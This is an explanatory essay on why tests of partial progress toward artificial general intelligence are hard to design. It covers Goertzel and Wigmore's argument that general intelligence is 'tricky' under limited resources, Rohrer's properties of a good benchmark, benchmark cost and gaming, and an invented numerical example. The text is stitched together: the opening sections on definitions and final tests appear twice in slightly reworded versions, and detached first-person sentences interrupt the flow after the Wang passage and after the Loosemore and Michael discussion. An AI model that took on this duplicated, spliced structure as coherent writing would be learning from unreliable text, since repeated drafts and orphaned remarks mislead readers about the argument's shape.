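# Measuring partial progress toward artificial general intelligence: why good intermediate tests are hard to design

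## Tests of finished general intelligence and tests of partial progress

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to learn and do the broad range of intellectual tasks that people can. For example, such a machine could take a university degree, then learn the bookkeeping at a small firm, then learn a card game from a colleague. Narrow AI, by contrast, is a specialised program for one task or a small fixed set of tasks. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not play draughts.

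The term "artificial general intelligence" grew out of that contrast. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001 for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that the term caught on among researchers who thought projects like Deep Blue had pulled the field away from its original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took the term as an insult to everyone else's work, and notes that some of the "narrow" research on games later helped advance machine intelligence.

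A system's generality is separate from its level of skill. As Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) were barely articulate but general. So a system can be weak at everything and still be partly general, with some but not all of the parts or abilities that a complete AGI needs. Anyone measuring partial progress has to grade such systems.

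A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, so that people can compare systems. OpenAI's MLE-Bench, for example, consists of 75 contests from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to build the best predictive model. A computation budget is the processing time, hardware or money that a system may use during a test. The main MLE-Bench setup allows 24 hours on a single graphics processor for each contest, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Gaming a test means passing it by a method made for that test, without the general ability that the test was meant to show. For example, a program that stores the answers to ten years of exam papers may well pass this year's exam without having learned anything about the subject.

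### A finish line with no halfway mark

Researchers have proposed several tests to show that human-level general intelligence has arrived, such as Alan Turing's test of passing for human in a text conversation, or a robot earning a university degree under the same grading as the other students. They disagree about which test is best, but *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (Goertzel and Wigmore, June 2011) reported broad agreement that a number of such goals "basically make sense". There was no comparable agreement on how to tell that a system is 25, 50 or 75 percent of the way there. Three years later, Goertzel's survey of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014), also concluded that measures of finished general intelligence were relatively straightforward, while measures of partial progress remained controversial.

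A partial score on a final test does not by itself show how close a system is to AGI. Suppose the robot student passes half its courses. Those could be the courses a good search engine would pass, leaving all the ones that need judgement or a working pair of hands. Or the robot could fail every course because it lacks one component, and pass them all the month after its builders add it. Converting a score into a distance from AGI requires a theory of how general intelligence develops, and researchers do not share one.

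Anyone can propose an intermediate test, meant to show how far a system has come, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen or answering questions about a story. Goertzel and Wigmore argue that passing such a test implies a certain amount of progress only if the system uses a certain kind of design and a certain theory of AGI is right. They observe that each test struck some researchers as the crux of the whole problem and others as something a narrow program could probably game, and that the only way to settle the matter was for many people to try very hard for a long time.

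Since 2011, it has become less clear what would count as finished AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test, and the society holds that no generally accepted empirical test exists. Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it still lacks a creative spark. Part of the disagreement is over the word "general", and each definition of it leads to a different way of measuring. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction he last updated in February 2026, distinguishes systems that can solve every problem people can solve, systems that can solve every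 computable problem, and systems that can at least attempt any problem they can represent.

I don't think this removes the asymmetry, though it does shrink it.

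## Tests of finished general intelligence and tests of partial progress

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to learn and do the broad range of intellectual tasks that people can. An example would be a machine that could take a university degree, then learn the bookkeeping at a small firm, then pick up a card game from a colleague. Narrow AI, by contrast, is a program built for one task or a small fixed set of tasks. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could not have played draughts.

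The term "artificial general intelligence" grew out of that contrast. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001 for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that the term caught on among researchers who thought projects like Deep Blue had pulled the field away from its original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took the term as a put-down of everyone else's work, and notes that some of the "narrow" research on games later helped advance machine intelligence.

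How general a system is differs from how well it performs. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a pocket calculator beats any human at arithmetic but does nothing else. The first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text), by contrast, were clumsy but general. So a system can be weak at everything and still be partly general, meaning that it is an unfinished AGI with only some of the parts or abilities that a complete one needs. Anyone measuring partial progress has to grade such systems.

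A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare systems. For example, OpenAI's MLE-Bench consists of 75 contests from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to build the best predictive model. A computation budget is the processing time, hardware or money that a system may use during a test. In the main MLE-Bench setup, it is 24 hours on a single graphics processor for each contest, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Gaming a test means passing it by a method made for that test, without the general ability it was meant to show. A program that stores the answers to ten years of exam papers may well pass this year's exam without any understanding of the subject.

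### A finish line with no halfway mark

Researchers have proposed several final tests to show that human-level general intelligence has arrived. The best known is Alan Turing's test of passing for human in a text conversation, and another requires a robot to earn a university degree under the same grading as other students. Researchers disagree about which test is best. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) reported broad agreement that a number of such goals "basically make sense", but they knew of no comparable agreement on how to tell that a system is 25, 50 or 75 percent of the way there. Three years later, Goertzel's survey of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014), likewise concluded that measures of partial progress remained controversial, while measuring the achievement of human-level general intelligence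 was relatively straightforward.

A partial score on a final test does not by itself show how close a system is to AGI. A robot student that passes half its courses may have passed only the ones a good search engine could pass, with all the courses that need judgement still remaining. Another robot might fail every course because it lacks one component, then pass them all the month after its builders add it. Converting partial scores into a distance from AGI requires a theory of how general intelligence develops, and researchers do not agree on one.

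According to Goertzel and Wigmore, passing an intermediate test (a test meant to show how far a system has come) implies a certain amount of progress only if the system uses a certain kind of design and a certain theory of AGI is right. Such tests are easy to propose. Examples include making coffee in a stranger's kitchen and answering questions about a story. Some researchers saw each test as the central problem of AGI, while others thought a narrow program could probably game it, and the only way to find out was to have many people try very hard for a long time.

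Since then, it has become less clear what would count as AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test, and the society holds that no generally accepted empirical test exists. Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it still lacks a creative spark. Part of the disagreement is over the word "general". *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction by Wang (2007, last updated February 2026), distinguishes three kinds of system: those that can solve every problem people can solve, those that can solve every computable problem, and those that can at least attempt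 any problem they can represent. Each definition leads to a different way of measuring.

So the asymmetry is smaller than it looked in 2011, but it remains. People arguing over Astra could at least check it against a list of proposed final tests, which is roughly what the AGI Society did. No such list yields an agreed percentage of progress for a weaker model. Even a near-perfect score on an intermediate test does not supply one. Astra reached 99.9 percent on one setup of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, but the organisation behind the benchmark cautions against reading a full score as proof of AGI. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind still found "no clear framework for measuring progress" toward AGI. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced the company's own framework and a public contest to build the missing tests.

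### Who wants an intermediate test

Developers have the most immediate use for a test of partial progress. A team with a half-built system and two ideas for its memory would like to know which idea brings it closer to general intelligence, years before the whole system works. Goertzel and Wigmore were in this position with their own project, OpenCog. They wanted results for their own information and to show to "skeptics, funding sources, potential collaborators".

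Funders have the same problem, and a bad test can mislead them too. In *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark*, Brandon Rohrer warned in 2010 that narrowing a task and building knowledge of it into the system produces more eye-catching results, which attract money. A funder who compares demonstrations will therefore tend to pay for narrow systems, even when the stated aim is general ones.

To predict when general AI will arrive, forecasters need to estimate how fast AI is progressing and how far it has left to go. About 1,900 of them have answered Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, and their combined estimate in late 2026 was April 2030. To estimate the rate of progress, many use a chart from the evaluator METR, which plots the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Transformer's *Against the METR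 graph* disputes the chart's prominence, but quotes one forecasting group that called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The chart doesn't show how performance on software tasks relates to general intelligence, so extrapolating from one to the other requires a separate assumption.

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence act, the U.S. Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee on AI systems that "approach or achieve" AGI, with a report due by 31 January 2027. To judge whether a system approaches AGI, the committee will need a way to measure partial progress. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has tried to provide a measure that policymakers can understand. Its *From PISA to AI* (June 2025) describes five-level scales in nine domains, such as language and creativity, with full human equivalence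 at the top. The OECD placed the systems of the time between levels 2 and 3, but those ratings stop at the end of 2024 and are badly out of date. The scales also rank abilities without fixing the distance between levels, so a system at level 3 is not necessarily three fifths of the way to human equivalence.

### What a good test would need

Rohrer, then at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, listed seven properties of a useful AGI benchmark:

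- Fitness: success on the benchmark solves the problem that researchers actually care about.
- Breadth: success takes the ability to solve many kinds of problem.
- Specificity: the result is a quantity and goes beyond pass or fail.
- Low cost: running the test does not use up too much time, money or power.
- Simplicity: someone with a secondary-school education can understand what it measures.
- Range: primitive systems and superhuman ones both get meaningful scores.
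- Task focus: the score depends on what a system does, whatever techniques its builders used.

Rohrer's example shows why fitness is worth mentioning, even though it sounds obvious. A company that cares about safety might judge itself by the number of reported injuries, but the easiest way to do well on that measure is for nobody to do any work. Something very similar has happened in AI. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38 percent of the airline tasks in the original version of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark.

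The usual final tests fall short in specificity and range. Turing's test returns only a pass or a fail, so a system that narrowly fails gets the same result as one that cannot form a sentence. Rohrer suggested calibrating such tests against people of different ages, or even other species, to get a finer scale. But comparisons between species can mislead, since rats sometimes judge risk and reward better than humans do. Rohrer pointed out that a scale based only on this skill would rank rodent-level intelligence above human-level intelligence.

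Task focus is hard to reconcile with Goertzel and Wigmore's view that passing an intermediate test can show progress only if the system has a certain kind of design, because a test with task focus ignores the system's design. Such a test has to rely mostly on breadth to prevent gaming. A specialised method may succeed at one task, but the hope is that it will not succeed at a thousand unrelated ones.

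But it is hard to make a test both broad and inexpensive. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), Sayash Kapoor and colleagues ran 9 AI models through 9 benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or a little under $2 each. All of the tasks take place on a computer, so they don't test physical abilities. A single run is also weak evidence, because the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. On τ-bench, performance can fall from 60 percent on single runs to 25 percent when the measure is consistency across eight. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that repeating all the runs eight times would cost roughly $320,000, without adding any new kinds of task. Each new task would also have to be run repeatedly with every model, which would multiply its cost.

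Breadth also conflicts with range. *Accelerating progress in Artificial General Intelligence* (Rohrer, 2011) outlined one benchmark in which a human coach directs a machine through a new task in an unfamiliar place, and another made up of more specific tasks. Rohrer described the coaching benchmark as extremely broad but perhaps idealistic. The collection of specific tasks suited systems that already existed, but it was narrower. This conflict is the more damaging one for measuring partial progress, because money does not fix it and every unfinished system may score zero on the broadest test.

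### Why the computation budget matters

Rohrer's list has no separate entry for how much computing a system may use while taking the test. This omission matters because, with unlimited computation, a very simple program can play perfect chess. It needs only the rules, since it can follow every possible line of play to the end of the game and pick the move with the best guaranteed result. There are roughly 10^120 possible games, so no real machine can do this, and Deep Blue had to look a limited number of moves ahead and judge the resulting positions with rules made for chess. Computing limits also matter outside games. AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, is uncomputable, so its designers had to define a second version, AIXItl, with limits on time and program length, as Wang notes. With unlimited computation, exhaustive search could replace cleverness. The hard question is what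 a system achieves with limited computation, and two systems with the same score may differ enormously in how much they used.

### The rival views and what divides them

Goertzel and Wigmore use limited resources to explain why partial progress is hard to test. They suggest that, under this constraint, general intelligence depends so sensitively on the details of how a system is built that some simpler specialised program will beat a half-built general system on any given test.

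Four other views compete with theirs. The first is that a wide enough set of tests covering human abilities gives a usable measure. Burnell and colleagues propose ten such abilities, from perception to social cognition. The second, more mathematical view is that any agent should be scored by a formula that averages over many possible environments and takes account of computation. The third, which follows the AI researcher François Chollet, is that tests should measure how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* defines intelligence this way. The fourth is that progress toward AGI is the wrong thing to measure. The psychologist Alison Gopnik gave one reason when she told Scientific American, "There’s no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural."

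These views differ on three factual questions. The first is whether a specialised program always passes a test before a partly general system does, as Goertzel and Wigmore's argument requires. The second is how much scores depend on the computation allowed, because a score that rises steeply with computation means little unless the amount used is reported. The third is whether general ability appears gradually or suddenly. If it appears suddenly, a system just short of the jump could score no better on any test than one years away from it.

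## The argument that general intelligence under limited resources is tricky

Goertzel and Wigmore published their argument in June 2011 as a short essay on Goertzel's blog. They wanted to explain why researchers kept disagreeing about which intermediate tests a narrow program could game. Their examples included the coffee test, the elementary-school reading curriculum, and learning an arbitrary video game from experience. Researchers also disagree about which tests are intermediate. Goertzel and Wigmore offered the coffee test as a check on unfinished systems, whereas the AGI Society listed it in September 2026 among the proposed tests of general intelligence itself.

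Goertzel and Wigmore suggested that the difficulty of designing a good intermediate test may come from the nature of general intelligence, in which case such a test might not exist. They did not claim to know this for sure. Another explanation is that nobody has been clever enough to think of the right test.

### The steps of the argument

Goertzel and Wigmore's central term is "tricky", which they use for any high-level property of a system that depends so sensitively on the details of the system's construction that a seemingly small change to them can make the property disappear. A computer program's ability to run is tricky, since deleting one bracket can stop the whole program. The weight of a suitcase is not tricky, since taking out a shirt reduces it only by the weight of the shirt. They kept the definition informal, though they thought a mathematical version would be worthwhile.

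Their main hypothesis is that general intelligence is tricky under limited computational resources. They allow that there could be many reasons for this and concentrate on one, cognitive synergy, which is the hypothesis that human-level general intelligence depends on several components that help one another. In OpenCog, the components include several memory systems, each with its own learning process.

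To illustrate, they suppose that a human-level AGI needs ten critical components. A system with all ten works at human level, one with eight is badly impaired, and one with six or seven can perhaps do hardly anything. On a page hosted by IIIM, an Icelandic AI institute, Goertzel compares the parts of the brain with the organs of the body, which evolution fitted closely to one another; a body with a heart and a liver but no lungs cannot function.

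The number ten is only an illustration. Goertzel and Wigmore suspect there are many routes to AGI. Another design might need seven components and be drastically impaired with five. They think the same pattern could occur in a system with no separate parts, whose builders adjust continuous quantities instead.

Cognitive synergy alone would not make intermediate tests useless. If the half-built system were the best one available, its low score would still be the highest so far, and an improvement would still be worth noticing. The argument therefore relies on a stronger premise, which the authors call tricky cognitive synergy. For any given task, some system is much simpler than any six of the ten components and performs much better than those six. Simpler systems then get the top scores, and a team that wants a better score has reason to abandon its general design. The authors conclude that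 any test will be easier for some narrow program than for a partly complete AGI.

Goertzel and Wigmore give two reasons why the stronger premise might be true. A component that must work with nine others may be harder to build than a stand-alone one. It may also have to be more complicated, because it needs the flexibility to handle both the problem and its interactions with the other components. Both possibilities matched their experience with OpenCog, where fitting an AI process tightly to the others tended to take more work than preparing a similar process to run alone.

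These reasons make it plausible that a team with one known task and a year to work on it will get further by building a specialised program. They are much less persuasive for the second task, or the twentieth, because by then the six-component system already exists and can attempt a new task with little extra work, while the builders of the specialised program have to start again. Which approach does better may well depend on how many tasks there are and whether the builders know them beforehand. The premise concerns "any given task" and so leaves out both factors.

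The authors described their arguments as qualitative and wrote, "We haven't proved anything here." They expected that, if they were right, a future science of AGI would contain theorems that improve on their conjectures.

### What limited resources contribute

The hypothesis is restricted to limited resources because a machine with unlimited computation could work without clever design. In the discussion under the essay, Goertzel wrote that completely general AGI is possible only with infinite computational resources, which known physics rules out. Every real system is therefore better at some things than at others, including people, whom Goertzel called one kind of "partial AGI". Goertzel and Monroe similarly argue in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence* that any real general intelligence will combine general principles with structures that reflect the tasks and environments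 it grew up with. A machine that could try every possibility would not need those structures, so its builders would have far fewer details to get right.

Trying every possibility fails in practice because of combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gains parts. A situation with 100 yes-or-no features has 2^100 possible states, about 10^30. A computer with 100 billion processors, each checking a billion states per second, would take about 400 years to go through them all. With ten more features, it would take about 400,000 years. More hardware only divides these times by a fixed factor, so a practical system needs shortcuts.

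*Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (Goertzel, 2017) ties the shortcuts to different kinds of memory. A general intelligence has to store facts, skills and experiences, and keep track of its goals and what deserves attention. Each kind of memory has its own methods for creating new knowledge, and each method faces its own combinatorial explosion. For example, a logical reasoner has too many possible chains of inference to follow, and a process that learns skills by varying small programs has too many variants to try. Goertzel claims that such processes can get past these explosions only by helping one another.

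Goertzel calls a process stuck when it has no available step that it rates as highly likely to bring the system significantly closer to its goals. Two processes have cognitive synergy if, in many situations, exactly one of them is stuck. The definition requires exactly one because two stuck processes can't help each other, and no help is needed if neither is stuck. Goertzel measures the synergy between two processes by adding up how often exactly one is stuck, and how badly. With three processes, he counts the cases in which two are stuck.

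Helping has a cost, because the stuck process has to hand over its unfinished work in a form that the other can use. In Goertzel's example, a system has concluded that Bob is nice and is trying to reach the further conclusion that Bob is helpful. It could do this by logical inference alone. Or it could translate the problem for an evolutionary learning process, which improves candidate programs by variation and selection, and then translate the answer back. Goertzel conjectures that, where there is synergy, the detour is often cheaper:

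cost of translating + cost of evolutionary learning + cost of translating back < cost of inference alone

This works only if the two processes represent things similarly enough that translating between them takes few resources. But if they are too similar, they will tend to get stuck in the same situations, so Goertzel expects synergy between processes that are related but not equivalent. He sees the same pattern in people. Someone who gives up on a problem may think of the answer later, after processing it unconsciously.

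The formal model clarifies cognitive synergy, but it neither supports nor weakens the stronger premise about simpler systems. It also does not by itself produce the collapse in the ten-component example. Two processes that are each stuck in half of all situations, but never in the same half, have as much synergy as the definition allows. Yet either one alone can handle half of all situations, which looks like ordinary partial progress. A collapse appears if tasks are long chains in which getting stuck once means failure. On a task with ten steps, each drawn independently from those situations, one process alone would succeed about once in a thousand attempts, while the pair would always succeed. So whether a half-built system is nearly useless depends on the tasks as well as the synergy.

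OpenCog's developers ran some experiments on synergy. In *Guiding Probabilistic Logical Inference with Nonlinear Dynamical Attention Allocation* (2014), Belayneh, Iklé and colleagues combined the project's logical reasoner with the component that allocates attention. On two standard test problems, the reasoner did adequately and the attention component added little. In *Controlling combinatorial explosion in inference via synergy with nonlinear-dynamical attention allocation* (2016), Goertzel, Belachew and colleagues reported better results on a very simple inference problem, where attention guided the reasoner and the reasoner directed attention to surprising new conclusions.

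This is weak support for a claim about what human-level intelligence requires. The 2014 result is also hard to interpret. Proponents of cognitive synergy can argue that the test problems were too easy to need it, but the result is equally consistent with synergy being unimportant. Goertzel acknowledged that his 2017 account of synergy within his own design was "hand-wavy" and an early step.

### An invented example with numbers

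A made-up example shows where the argument works and where it has a gap. Suppose a complete AGI has ten parts, and an unfinished one with k parts scores (k/10)^6 on every task, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sixth power represents synergy between the parts, so the early parts add almost nothing and the last few add a lot. A system with six parts scores 0.05, one with eight scores 0.26, and one with nine scores 0.53.

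Now suppose a specialised program scores 0.6 on its own task and zero on everything else. On that task it beats all three unfinished systems, including the one missing only one part. A funder who looked only at this task would rank the specialised program's makers ahead of the team that has nearly built an AGI. Goertzel and Wigmore describe this situation.

The ranking changes if the test consists of 20 unannounced tasks and the specialised program can do only one of them. Its average is then 0.6/20 = 0.03, and it loses even to the six-part system. Tricky cognitive synergy can still be true here, because someone could build a simple program that scores 0.6 for each of the 20 tasks. But the builders would have to know which 20 programs to build, so the argument covers only tasks that they know in advance.

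Keeping the tasks secret matters a great deal in this example, because a team could assemble several specialised programs, each scoring 0.6 on a task that the team correctly guessed or saw in a leak. The table gives the smallest number of tasks the team must know for such a collection to win.

| Parts in the unfinished AGI | Its score on every task | Known tasks, out of 20, with which specialised programs win |
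|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.05 | 2 |
| 7 | 0.12 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 9 |
| 9 | 0.53 | 18 |

A hidden test is therefore least robust for the least complete systems, which are the ones an intermediate test is meant to measure. Two leaked tasks are enough for the specialised programs to outscore a six-part system.

The example also depends on how strong the synergy between the parts is. If the score were (k/10)^20 instead, a system with eight parts would score 0.01, less than the program that knows a single task. A nine-part system would still beat that program, with 0.12. Hiding the tasks therefore makes intermediate tests work only if the synergy isn't too strong.

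Even when the hidden test ranks systems correctly, its scores are not percentages of progress. The system with eight of its ten parts is 80 percent complete by number of parts but scores 0.26. Someone who knew the right power was six could work backwards from 0.26 to eight parts, but knowing the power amounts to having a theory of how general intelligence develops.

### Objections in the discussion under the essay

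Some readers saw this gap, or something close to it. Russell Wallace wrote on an AGI mailing list, from which Goertzel posted extracts, that the essay's title question had a simple answer, "Because of the G." A general system performs well at many different tasks, so acing a single test doesn't show how many other things it can do. Wallace concluded that the only somewhat reliable measure would be a test made up of many tasks. Tim Tyler added that a machine could generate the tests, an approach Shane Legg had reported using.

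Goertzel replied that someone would still have to decide how much weight each kind of task gets, and that different weightings would rank different systems first. Suppose that system A scores 0.9 on language tasks and 0.1 on spatial tasks, and system B does the reverse. If 60 percent of the tasks involve language, A leads by 0.58 to 0.42, and if 60 percent are spatial, B leads by the same margin. This is a serious problem for comparing different kinds of system, but less so for a team that wants to know if its own system is improving, because a system that gets better at everything scores higher under any weighting. Goertzel also argued that, until an AGI is rather advanced, it will not outperform a "grab-bag" of specialised programs on an average over narrow tasks.

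Goertzel disagreed with Tyler that intelligence testing was a solved problem, because the existing tests had been shown to work only on people. In people, skill at verbal analogies goes along with many other useful abilities, but the narrow programs that solved analogy problems reasonably well at the time had no other useful abilities. A good score can therefore be strong evidence of general ability in a person but almost no evidence of it in a machine. Goertzel had similar doubts about another reader's suggestion to use a text compression prize as a measure.

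Richard Loosemore, who had made related arguments before, thought general intelligence was even trickier than the essay implied. He described the problem as a mapping from mechanisms to behaviour, where each possible design produces some behaviour. Developers would like this mapping to be smooth, so that a small change in design is enough to make a system slightly better. Loosemore believed it is often so uneven that a small improvement in behaviour requires a massive change in the mechanism, which developers may never find. They would adjust their system endlessly without making progress or knowing why. His solution was to stay as close as possible to the design of the human mind, on the theory that evolution had already found a region where the mapping is fairly smooth.

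Goertzel agreed that there was trickiness inside most of OpenCog's modules as well as between them, but he was more hopeful that careful analysis could produce a design that works. If Loosemore is right, gaming is not the only problem for testing. A test score describes behaviour, so two systems with almost identical scores could be years of work apart, and a funder could not tell even from an honest score how much work remained.

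Loosemore also suggested looking at how a system had acquired its skills. A machine that could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen would interest Loosemore only if it had a history of learning skills up to and including that one. Goertzel called this sensible but thought developers could game it too. They could program the finished skill and have the system reveal it step by step, as though it were learning. This works if the examiners see only a history that the developers supply. It would be much harder if the examiners chose what to teach and watched the lessons, though this would again be a test on unannounced tasks.

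Tom Michael, a reader who worked in neuropsychological assessment, raised a different difficulty. Psychologists can reliably measure whether someone with a brain injury has trouble planning. But planning depends on many processes working together, so it is very hard to tell which ones the injury has damaged. Michael thought neuropsychology needed simpler tasks that isolate single processes. In AI, he noted, simpler tasks are probably the ones narrow programs solve most easily. A test designer therefore has to choose between complex tasks, which do not reveal what is missing, and simple ones, which narrow programs can probably pass.

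Goertzel pointed out that AI developers have an advantage over psychologists because they can look inside their system, make small adjustments and observe the effects. When an anonymous reader argued that progress might be hard to measure only for projects that rely on cognitive synergy, such as OpenCog, Goertzel similarly accepted that developers can measure progress within a given approach, though the measure makes sense only to the extent that one has confidence in the approach. He thought the hard part was finding a measure that is based purely on what a system accomplishes and requires no knowledge of its internals or belief in its principles.

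I would count this as a large concession if developers were the only people who needed such tests.

Developers around 2011 could use such a measure on their own system, but a government committee or a funder choosing between rival designs is usually not firmly confident in any one approach.

### Goertzel's prediction for unannounced tasks

In the same exchange, Goertzel considered what a purely external test would require. Its designers would need a wide variety of tasks, different in kind from one another and unknown to competitors in advance, and would then watch the systems learn to perform them. Goertzel thought that such a test was complicated but promising, and that "if done right" it might prevent gaming by specialised programs and by collections of them. This is an exception to the essay's conclusion, which applied to any test.

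But Goertzel expected the test to be of little use for most of the way to AGI. He predicted that most AGI programs would perform very poorly on it until they reached a critical level of internal completeness, such as the point where cognitive synergy becomes effective. Their abilities would then jump sharply and improve steadily afterward. He called this point the "AGI Sputnik Moment".

If the prediction is right, a hidden test is fair but uninformative during the years when developers most need information. The invented example illustrates this, even though its sixth power is fairly mild. If each score is treated as the chance of passing a task, a five-part system would fail all 20 tasks about 73 percent of the time and a six-part system about 38 percent, so a team that had just added the sixth part could easily see no change.

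The anonymous reader agreed that only a fairly advanced AGI would pass, but doubted that any problem is completely new. On this view, every problem belongs to some abstract category, and a system can solve it with techniques it has learned or its programmers have supplied. A developer could therefore count how many narrow tasks the system solves without being programmed specifically for each one. The reader admitted that this count wouldn't measure progress in absolute terms, since nobody knows how far away the goal is, but thought there would at least be a "felt progress".

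Goertzel's prediction implies a long stretch of very low scores on varied, unannounced tasks, while the reader's view suggests a gradual increase. This difference makes the prediction easier to check than the essay itself. Systems that earned middling scores on such tasks and improved steadily over several years would count against the prediction.

### Whether the argument excuses a lack of results

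In their essay, Goertzel and Wigmore advised AGI developers not to worry too much about producing compelling intermediate results. They wrote that two thirds of an AGI system may not be much use, just as two thirds of a human brain may not be. A lack of impressive results therefore might not mean a project is on the wrong path.

This conclusion is convenient for researchers who have not finished building an AGI. By 2011, Goertzel had spent more than a decade on such systems, working on Webmind from 1997, the Novamente Cognition Engine from 2001 and OpenCog from 2008. Goertzel (2021) later wrote in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* that all of them had supported some narrow practical applications, but that their AGI experiments aimed more at understanding the problem than at impressive practical results.

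The authors anticipated the suspicion that they wanted to avoid testing their software. They wrote that they had no such desire and wanted to understand why good intermediate goals were so hard to find. They said they enjoyed producing exciting results where that made sense, and they promised to celebrate if anyone found a compelling way to measure partial progress.

There is no particular reason to doubt the authors' sincerity, but a funder would still struggle to tell a sound project that is two thirds complete from one that will never work, because both would have little to show. Suppose a funder thinks one project in ten is sound, and expects 90 percent of the sound projects and all of the unsound ones to have no impressive results after ten years. Ten years without results should lower the funder's estimate that a given project is sound from 10 percent to about 9 percent. The lack of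 results is barely evidence against the project, as the authors say. But the project is still probably unsound, and the funder has no obvious way to find out whether it is.

Tests within one approach can help a little. A team can state in advance what a new component should add, then measure whether it does. The OpenCog experiments on reasoning and attention were small tests of this kind, and the 2014 experiment shows that such tests can have disappointing results. Successful predictions on harder and harder problems would be decent evidence that a design was working, long before the whole system could do anything impressive. An outsider would still need to understand the design well enough to tell whether the predictions were demanding.

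### Later versions, 2014 to 2026

Goertzel's later work gave more prominence to cognitive synergy and less to the claim about specialised programs. The subtitle of *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 1* (Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller, 2014) includes cognitive synergy as part of "A Path to Advanced AGI". The book describes a design called CogPrime, which Goertzel later renamed PrimeAGI.

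In his 2021 restatement, Goertzel still says that reaching a reasonably high degree of general intelligence with limited resources "relies heavily" on cognitive synergy, in which different learning processes share their intermediate states and help each other out of dead ends. His list of 23 key points does not include the claim that some simpler program always beats an incomplete AGI.

It does include another reason why partial progress is hard to measure. Goertzel holds that intelligence is open-ended and that no single number, or even a fixed list of numbers, can capture it. People can still measure particular aspects of an intelligent system, such as its skill at achieving goals. If he is right, the question of whether a system is 50 percent of the way to general intelligence has no single answer, even if general intelligence is not tricky. He made a related remark to Musser in September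 2026, when he called the human level "an arbitrary point", which would make any percentage of the distance to it at best a convention.

By then Goertzel was also describing AI that seemed general and useful but unfinished. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, Goertzel (2026) wrote that AGI researchers had always known the technology would one day get close enough to human-level generality to cause widespread alarm, and added, "Well, here we are." That same month he told Musser that GPT-6 Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself, but that its speed let him get more done.

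These remarks are hard to reconcile with the ten-component example, in which a system that lacks two components is dramatically impaired. Current models may have already passed the critical level that Goertzel predicted in 2011, and what they still lack may matter less than the example suggests. Or incomplete general systems may become useful much earlier than he and Wigmore expected. Astra's usefulness in 2026 fits both explanations, so telling them apart requires looking at how earlier, weaker models performed on tasks that their developers had not seen.

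## The view that covering many human abilities gives a usable measure

Other researchers have worked out in detail how a test made up of many tasks, like the one Russell Wallace suggested, could work. They list human abilities, test a system on each one, and measure its progress by how much of the list it covers.

AGI is by definition broad, so a broad test measures the property itself, whereas a chess match measures at best a sign of it. Psychologists have spent more than a century developing tests of human abilities, and test designers can build on that work. Developers can also use the results to see which abilities their system lacks. Individual items can be gameable as long as gaming the whole list is harder than building a system that has the abilities, which becomes more plausible as the list gets longer and more varied.

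### The Knoxville roadmap

In October 2009, AGI researchers met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to draw up a roadmap for their field. Adams, Arel and colleagues, including Goertzel, published the outcome as *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). Because human intelligence is so varied, they considered a comprehensive, fine-grained measurement system practically impossible and aimed for a rough one. Their end goal, taken from the early AI leader Nils Nilsson, was systems that can learn to do most of the work people do for pay.

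The roadmap takes its conditions for a worthwhile test from a 2010 paper by Laird and Wray. The environment should be complex and changing, and contain other agents. The tasks should be varied and new. The system should exist over a long period and have limited computational resources. Adams and colleagues added that the system should not be able to rely on a fixed library of objects and events. They expected these conditions to exclude most narrow programs from the start. Goertzel and Wigmore's hypothesis also depends on the limit on computational resources, but the roadmap does not specify how limited the resources should be.

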